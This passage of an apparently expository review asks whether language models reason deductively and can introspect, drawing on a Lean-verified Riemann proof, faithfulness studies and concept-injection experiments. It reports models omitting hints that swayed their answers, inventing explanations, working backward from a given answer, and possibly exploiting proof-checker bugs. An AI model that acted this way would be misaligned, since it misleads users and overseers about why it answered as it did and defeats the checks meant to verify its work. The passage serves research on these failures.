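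The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. On text alone, the gap between models and people seems to have closed. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to advertise that ordinary people outscored every model. Its makers have now crossed that claim out. (The human score, 83.7%, came from only nine people.)

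### Who did what in the Riemann proof

While models were still miscounting mugs, they were also producing some of the longest valid arguments in existence. Kelly and colleagues themselves mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The best documented case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People announce proofs of it every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

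*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had them combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered them to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His example involves an older argument by Stepanov that proves a counterpart of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over something equals zero, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. They were considering chains of operations called theta lifts as a substitute. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should be √*X* lifts long. For a sum up to a million, that means a thousand lifts, each imitating one degree of multiplicity.

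Alpöge works for Anthropic, and this is his own account. The amount of human guidance also varies a lot. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta journalist who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert steering with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

According to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), the proof consists of one very hard estimate about sums over primes, followed by more familiar arguments that derive the hypothesis from it. Lean's kernel checked the whole chain, but it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a file containing only the official statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof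 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof used an unaltered copy of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, so nobody had changed a definition to make the theorem easier. The proof also uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

None of these checks explains the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. His page also covers a shortened version of the proof, dated five days after the original, so the argument Claude and Alpöge first released was evidently longer than necessary.

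### What a valid proof shows about its source

A checker can make a reliable system out of an unreliable generator. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a lemma one time in ten. Its chance of proving a hundred lemmas in a row, each on the first try, is one in 10¹⁰⁰. If a checker rejects each failed proof and the model tries again, it will need about a thousand attempts in total to prove all hundred.

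The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence of how reliably Claude reasons. The original release has 175,187 files. A model writing that many without feedback would need an error rate of about one file in 250,000 to have an even chance of getting them all right. If it had feedback, it could make mistakes often, as long as it fixed them.

The checker ensures soundness but can't guide the proof, since it accepts a true but useless lemma as readily as a useful one. When Claude proposed √*X*, no checker could have confirmed that a chain of that length would lead to the hypothesis. Whatever produced the suggestion was choosing among possible routes, and a rule of thumb can do that safely, as in A* search. Someone who thinks models are bags of heuristics can accept all of this, but they must allow that the heuristics can propose correct lemmas often enough and combine them into long chains,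 which is much more than the word "heuristic" usually suggests.

Human mathematicians also find proofs by intuition. They follow analogies, try things that fail, and write out the deduction afterwards. If finding proofs this way meant that Claude can't reason deductively, then mathematicians couldn't either. But a trained mathematician can also check a step without a computer, using the same rules whatever the subject. Whether a model is comparable to a mathematician therefore depends on how well it can tell a valid step from an invalid one on its own.

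A little evidence on that comes from the same week. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo agrees that the draft has problems, so the models presumably found real ones. But finding some errors in a long draft is much easier than certifying that a proof has none, and nobody has counted how many errors the models missed or reported wrongly.

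The division of labor between generator and checker also works only if the generator can't get an invalid proof past the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response, Breitner built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. It was one of several checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, so an exploit would have had to work on all of them.

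### Renaming the library

Lean would allow a much cleaner renaming test than menus or ciphers, because its kernel ignores names. Researchers could replace every name in Mathlib with a meaningless one, such as "q417" for "prime", and every proof in the library would still be valid. They could then ask a model to prove new lemmas in both versions of the library, without showing it whether Lean accepted its attempts as it worked.

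A test should count invalid steps separately from valid steps that make no progress. Renaming a term such as "prime" should produce more valid but unhelpful steps in any reasoner, people included, because a good name hints at which theorem to try. It should not produce more invalid steps if the model is applying rules of inference, but it should if the model is relying on what usually goes with the word.

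A harder version would swap familiar names instead of removing them, so that "even" meant odd and "odd" meant even. GPT-4 turned correct letters into a more plausible word, and a model with the same weakness would write steps that are true of ordinary even numbers but false in the library. The researchers would also need to vary the length of the proofs. A sound procedure that occasionally slips should make about as many mistakes per step in a proof of 500 steps as in one of 50, while a model that fails as GPT-4.1 did should write less and guess more as the proofs get longer.

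Anthropic may already be able to partly answer this, if it kept a record of the attempts that Lean rejected on the way to the Riemann proof. The share of files that passed the first time would show how much of the reliability came from Claude and how much from the checker. Files furthest from anything already in Mathlib would be the most informative.

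## Why false explanations are taken to show a lack of metacognition

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But when they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before, one estimating the sum and one working out its last digit.

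They conclude that the model has a capability "which it does not have 'metacognitive' insight into". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder drew a much stronger conclusion in a video. As quoted in the blog post *Sabrina [sic] Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), she said the exchange "shows very clearly that Claude has no self-awareness". She argued that the model treats the follow-up question as a separate text-prediction task, so its account has no connection with what it did.

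### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

1. A system with metacognition has access to the method it uses.
2. A system with that access describes its method correctly when asked.
3. Claude's description matches a textbook, not the computation that produced its answer.
4. Therefore Claude has no access to its method, and lacks metacognition.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

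People who think a model assembles a small program for each input can offer a reason why the model would lack this access. On their view, the program for 36 + 59 exists only while the network is working on that input. The weights contain the parts and the input determines which of them switch on, but nothing records the combination. The question "how did you get that?" is a new input that triggers a different program for explaining sums, and nothing would be left of the old program for it to consult.

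However, a general procedure would leave no description of itself either. The small network that Wu and colleagues trained to trace variables had a general mechanism, but it couldn't have explained anything because it had only seen short programs. A false explanation is therefore no evidence that a model reached its answer with a bag of heuristics.

A model can reread its written chain of thought, but not the program of heuristics it assembles for an input. If the only problem were that models don't store these programs, their explanations should be accurate whenever they have written out their reasoning.

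### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes which factors caused the answer and how. In a common test, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known early experiments, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. In one, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

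Those models are long out of date, but reasoning models also leave out causes of their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little, but the scoring can't explain the 50-point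 gap between the highest and lowest rates.

It also matters which part of a model's output one examines. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning models wrote before answering with the answers they gave users, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
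| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

These figures come from a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without recognizing that it changed the answer. Still, in more than half of the cases, the model's notes mentioned the hint but its response to the user did not.

Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 tries, in one case reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered "no" to the second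 in 126 of 200 tries, in one case ignoring the hemispheres and arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general bias toward "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on about 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. The researchers acknowledge that changing the order of the names might also have changed which facts a model recalled. But they could partly predict the bias from the models' internal activity before any reasoning began, which suggests that the models had settled on some answers before writing the arguments for them.

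Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem containing a cosine that it could not easily calculate, along with a hint that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the 4 to get 0.8.

A model may write a valid-looking argument that played no part in reaching its conclusion, which is a serious problem for claims about deduction. The problem is smaller when the model needs the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found chains of thought tend to be faithful if the model can't do the task without them. It also cites 2026 work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

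### Reasons the models could read

These results don't rule out that the models had access to the cause. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a reason into a model's chain of thought, where the model treated it as its own. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence telling the model to leave Einstein out. Some versions gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans) and others a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

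| Model | Still listed the expected item: extreme reason | Still listed it: plausible reason | Gave the inserted reason when asked: extreme | Gave it when asked: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

(Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time.)

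The models usually followed the inserted sentence, then gave a different explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Honest replies were rarer, but one referred to an instruction in the model's private "think" section, so the model could evidently still read the text.

The most informative results come from Qwen3-235B, which gave the plausible reason 71% of the time and the extreme one 18% of the time, although both were in the same place and equally easy to read. The difference must come from what the model tends to say about such reasons, not from what it can access. Young cites a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time on 445 logic puzzles.

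These results are strong evidence against the premise that a system with access to its own method would describe it correctly, because a model can fail to report a cause even when that cause is stated in text it can read. However, reading a sentence is much easier for a model than inspecting its own circuits, so a model that did report such causes might still have no access to how it adds.

### Whether the explanations are false or incomplete

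Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a cause and still be accurate about what it includes, since a few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a network. In their tests on small models, at least 80% of explanations didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the chain of thought in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the model had been using reasoning that the standard test would dismiss as unfaithful.

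When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 explanations for the same question. If every explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about that high. The result therefore shows that the model can mention the professor, but not that it usually does. For hints hidden in formatting or in a pattern of black squares, drawing more explanations hardly increased the chance of a mention.

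Barez and colleagues classify Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 as incomplete too, since it omits the model's shortcuts. The account is partly right, because the path for the last digit does combine a 6 and a 9. But Claude also said that it carried the 1, and Lindsey and colleagues found no such step, so that part is false rather than incomplete.

One could reply that the question was ambiguous. When a teacher asks how a pupil got 95, a good answer shows why 95 is correct, and explaining that you carry the 1 does that. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that it is unfair to demand a trace of internal activity from a model, because people explain what they said by justifying it, not by listing which neurons fired. This would excuse "you add the ones and carry the 1", but it is less convincing for "I added the ones and carried the 1", which is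 a claim about what the model did.

### Right about the rule, wrong about the answer

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes the opposite failure, in which models state a rule correctly but don't follow it. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it said to line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left, and it correctly compared the same two numbers as an example.

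Models may get the comparison between 9.11 and 9.9 wrong partly because "9.11" has other meanings. When Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat continue "9.11 is a", the suggestions included "day", "date" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". A rule of thumb triggered by such associations could easily override the numerical comparison.

Zhang calls the general condition "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that models keep instructions and calculations in separate places. To test this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms, as instructions, as equations, and as sentences that included the result. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the vectors for the instructions formed a separate group, while those for the equations and the sentences were closer together. But in Zhang's examples, the equations and sentences include the answer and the instructions don't, so the vectors may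 differ because the texts differ in content. The location of a text's vector also doesn't show which circuits the model would use to do the arithmetic.

Zhang also claims that the transformer design rules out reliable symbolic computation within the network. This is too strong, because Smolensky and colleagues built a transformer that follows symbolic rules exactly, and Wu and colleagues trained one that traces variables almost without error. The claim also does not cover models that use tools or write out their reasoning, which is how people now use them for difficult tasks.

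Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly, but when it explained how, it described the textbook method rather than the one it had used. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described the textbook method for making a comparison but got the comparison wrong. Together, these failures are still good evidence for the narrower claim that explaining a procedure and carrying it out are separate skills in these models.

### What training rewards

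Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model's explanation of a sum can differ from its method because it learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learns to do sums through whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate. Nearly every explanation of 36 + 59 in a textbook or on a homework site involves carrying the 1. During training on such text, a model did well by predicting "carried the 1", however its own circuits added, and would have done worse by predicting a true description of its two paths.

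Later training doesn't usually correct these false explanations, because a person rating the model's answers can check that 95 is right and that the explanation makes sense, but can't see the circuits. An accurate description of an unusual method might get a lower rating than a false explanation that describes the familiar method.

This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose one model has some access to its method and another has none, but both learned to explain arithmetic from the same textbooks. Both will say that they carried the 1. We can't tell from the explanation which model we are talking to, so it is hardly evidence either way. But the lack of reward could also explain why a model never developed such access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal workings when training rewards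 it.

### People who misreport their reasons

If false explanations showed a lack of metacognition, people would lack it too. The blog post on Hossenfelder's video gives an example from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who asked children to crawl about ten meters and then describe what they had done. Four-year-olds generally said they moved both arms and then both legs, or the reverse, but they had all moved an arm and then the opposite leg. Children could not describe this correctly until about age seven, although they had been crawling competently for years.

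Adults make similar mistakes when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair much more often than the leftmost, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

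In another experiment, people memorized pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a brand of detergent, but they said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to the arithmetic case. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When someone was stuck, Maier would brush against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Many people soon thought of tying a weight to one cord to make a pendulum. Most did not mention the hint when they explained how they got the idea. One, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

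Nisbett and Wilson think that people in such situations work out a plausible cause for their behavior instead of looking inward. As evidence, they point out that people who had only read about an experiment gave much the same reasons as its participants. Claude's explanation also looks like this kind of inference, since anyone who knew how schools teach addition could have written it without observing Claude.

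Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied explanations that must be at least partly wrong. People chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had "chosen" the face they had rejected. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone has consulted the real cause of their choice.

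The most dramatic cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right hemisphere. When picking out related pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with the right hand and to a shovel with the left, which the right hemisphere controls. Asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel in terms of chickens.

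This patient had lost access to one cause, which nobody has shown for Claude. Yet nobody would conclude that the patient had no self-awareness. For the same reason, the experiments with healthy people show only that people are often wrong about what caused their behavior, not that they lack metacognition. We should draw the same narrow conclusion about Claude, which is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues did. The comparison doesn't show that Claude has any metacognition, though. We credit people with it because of other evidence, for example that they can often tell whether they will recognize a name they can't recall.

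Researchers dispute what these experiments show even about people. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stocking study is wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A preference for the right-hand side is a pattern across many shoppers, and the experimenters found it by counting. A shopper could be completely accurate about which thoughts went into a choice without knowing about that pattern.

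### Access to results and access to methods

*Telling More Than We Can Know* quotes the psychologist George Mandler, who wrote that in many mental systems "only the products of cognitive and mental processes are available". For example, most people can recall their mother's maiden name at once but don't know how they recalled it.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish between a small set of representations that a language model can report and manipulate and a much larger amount of processing that it can't. In their line-length experiment, for example, changing the length that a model reported did not move its line breaks.

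If access to results is enough for metacognition, the first premise of the argument is false, because someone can monitor whether they know a name without knowing how memory works. Lindsey and colleagues, who find that the model has no "metacognitive" insight into how it does addition, also use the word for circuits that track what the model knows.

The distinction doesn't fully excuse the model's account of how it added 36 and 59, because its method had intermediate results. A model that could report them might have said that the sum was near 92 and had to end in 5. People can often report theirs, for instance by saying that they added 60 to 36 and took away 1. Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate results of a longer calculation by Claude Opus 4.5 among the representations they consider reportable. But they studied newer models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we don't know whether Haiku's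 rough estimate was ever in a form it could have put into words.

### What a later pass can still read

While a transformer writes its explanation, attention can draw on its internal activity at every earlier position in the conversation, including the one where it produced "95". The claim that nothing is left to consult is therefore also wrong. The follow-up question doesn't change that earlier activity, because earlier positions can't draw on later ones. The software normally keeps the parts that attention needs in memory to avoid recalculating them.

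Each layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions. Suppose a model has 30 layers and its estimate of a sum first appears in the output of layer 20. At any later position, the first layer that can read this estimate is layer 21, which leaves ten layers to turn it into words. Writing more tokens doesn't remove this limit unless one of them expresses the estimate, because only written text is fed back into the first layer.

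Also, attention reads the activity that each layer produced, not a list of the neurons that produced it. This is a little like finding intermediate sums on a scrap of paper without the working between them. Even a model that used all this information would have to infer some of its method from the results.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model could sometimes detect a change that researchers had made only to its stored activity from earlier text, so later passes can use at least some of the information in that activity.

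Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for such use in ordinary explanations. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, this made the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more likely. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

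These numbers could arise either because the pass that writes the explanation never uses the information about the expert, or because it uses that information without mentioning it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the model's activity that represented which option the expert had named, then changed the activity along that direction. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately, and changing the activity along it clearly affected what the model was about to write.

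However, the same procedure run on scrambled labels produced a direction that had 61–76% as much effect, even though it could not represent the expert's choice. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model at that point, regardless of what the direction represented. The fourth model passed this kind of check on one measure, but the real and scrambled changes differed in size, which could explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh's verdict is "not established", because the explanation may still depend on the expert's opinion through a part of the network that the tests didn't reach.

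## What tests of self-monitoring and introspection have found

A model's false account of its method is weak evidence about metacognition, so researchers have also looked for tests that don't depend on such accounts. Some test whether a model can tell what it knows. Others test whether it notices a change researchers made to its internal activity, or whether it can describe what drives its choices. A model could do well on one test and badly on the rest.

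### Known names and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. The model apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. But when they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, it continued with "pickleball". Training on ordinary text rewards plausible guesses like this, and later training teaches the model to avoid them when it acts as an assistant.

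The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active whenever a name appears, strengthen it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

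Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably only part of what determines whether the model answers.

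The model's check on whether it knows an answer can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined the Karpathy question too.

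This is a modest form of metacognition, since the circuit monitors something related to whether the model knows the answer and controls whether it gives one. But the circuit seems to monitor familiarity, which is a heuristic. Someone who recognizes a researcher's name can usually name a paper by that researcher, but the circuit fails when familiarity and knowledge don't match. People rely on the same cue. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work from 1997 in which people's judgments of how well they had memorized something could come from familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

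### Guessing and declining

A broader test is to ask a model many factual questions and count how often it guesses. Its guessing rate is the number of questions it answers wrongly, divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines to answer.

This rate matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it measures a mixture of self-knowledge and caution. A model that would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all might decline 95 of them at random and answer the other five, getting about three right and two wrong. Its guessing rate would be 2 out of the 97 questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 2%, even though it can't tell which answers it knows. A model with a high rate may be able to tell that it doesn't know an answer, but guess anyway because its training rewarded lucky guesses. Separating self-knowledge from caution would also require counting how often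 a model declines questions that it gets right when required to answer.

Psychologists have a way of making this separation, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, explain. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average. Sensitivity means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the mistakes. One common measure of sensitivity corrects for how good the model is at the task:

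M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

*d*′ measures how well the model distinguishes right options from wrong ones, and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence separates its right answers from its errors. A meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the information it used to answer.

The survey cites ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence in words or numbers, and 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers calculated confidence from the models' token probabilities. The figures come from different studies of different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of a model's internal information about its own reliability is missing from what it tells the user. One reason may be that stated confidence is coarse. When researchers asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the replies used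 just three values.

Overall, Liu, Gani and colleagues rate models' sensitivity as weak to moderate. Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with the task, and reasoning models predict no better than others. In one study, long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging those answers, though the study tested only digit manipulation.

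### Injecting a concept

A model can judge from the prompt whether a name is familiar. A stricter test is to question the model about something that isn't in the text. This tests introspection, meaning a report on an internal state that the state itself causes, rather than one the model infers from outside evidence.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the best-known version, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activity at one layer just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added a multiple of that vector to the model's activity during a different conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

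A response counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first might only have noticed that it kept writing about it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study (both since replaced), succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

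Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes models more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not say yes more often. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make a model more likely to talk about bread, and reporting an injected thought would give it a chance to do so. But when the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. It did much worse when the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, and 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

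In another of his experiments, closer to everyday use, he showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", on its behalf. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model was evidently checking its earlier activity, which later passes can still read.

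### Noticing something without knowing what

Other groups have since repeated the main experiment on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of the trials with usable responses, and in none of the 80 trials without an injection. They named the right concept in at most 14% and 13% of trials.

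Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly perceived the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, and right ones usually came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the response began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct guesses to the injected vector steering what the model writes.

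*Latent Introspection* may seem to contradict this, because it found that a model's stored activity still carried information about which concept had been injected earlier. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the detection mechanism may not use that information.

They also found a stronger bias toward yes than Lindsey had. At many layers, the injected models were just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that they had been. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so the bias doesn't explain all of its yes answers, but detection rates from a single yes-or-no question are clearly too high.

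Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit that Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injected concepts. They found "gate" features that produce a default answer of no, and earlier features that respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. The known-name circuit works in much the same way, with a default response that some evidence can switch off. Different concepts activated different early features, but these suppressed a common set of gates. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

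The circuit develops in training that follows the initial phase on ordinary text. Before this later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. But the later training can also hide the ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Success rates in these experiments may therefore be low partly because models have learned to deny having thoughts.

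### An unusual state or an altered one

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my activity was altered" and "something is odd" were true in exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injection too. The models could not reliably tell the two apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer, so they may be detecting oddness in general.

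Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They labeled ten tokens, injected a concept at one or none of them, and asked the model to identify which one, if any. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use text it had already written.

| Model | Named the right position (chance: 10%) | Correctly said "none" |
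|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Results varied widely around these averages. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama correctly said "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also tested only the 300 concepts that had worked best beforehand. Still, a general tendency to say yes would not help a model identify the right position out of ten. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, had already found that the yes-or-no test partly measures this tendency, and that asking which of ten sentences was injected holds up better.

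Zou and colleagues also replaced a token with the concept word without changing the model's internal activity. The models rarely picked out the position of the out-of-place word. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, though one odd word is a milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed.

The remaining disagreement is about what to call the ability. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal state by an internal route and isn't just that state put into words. Singh and colleagues require a representation *about* the state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a total exceeded some threshold, and be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. On the definition used here, the models do introspect, but they report very little about their internal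 states.

### Describing what drives a choice

An account of one's own decisions shows special access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison with people, and the outsiders gave much the same reasons as the participants.

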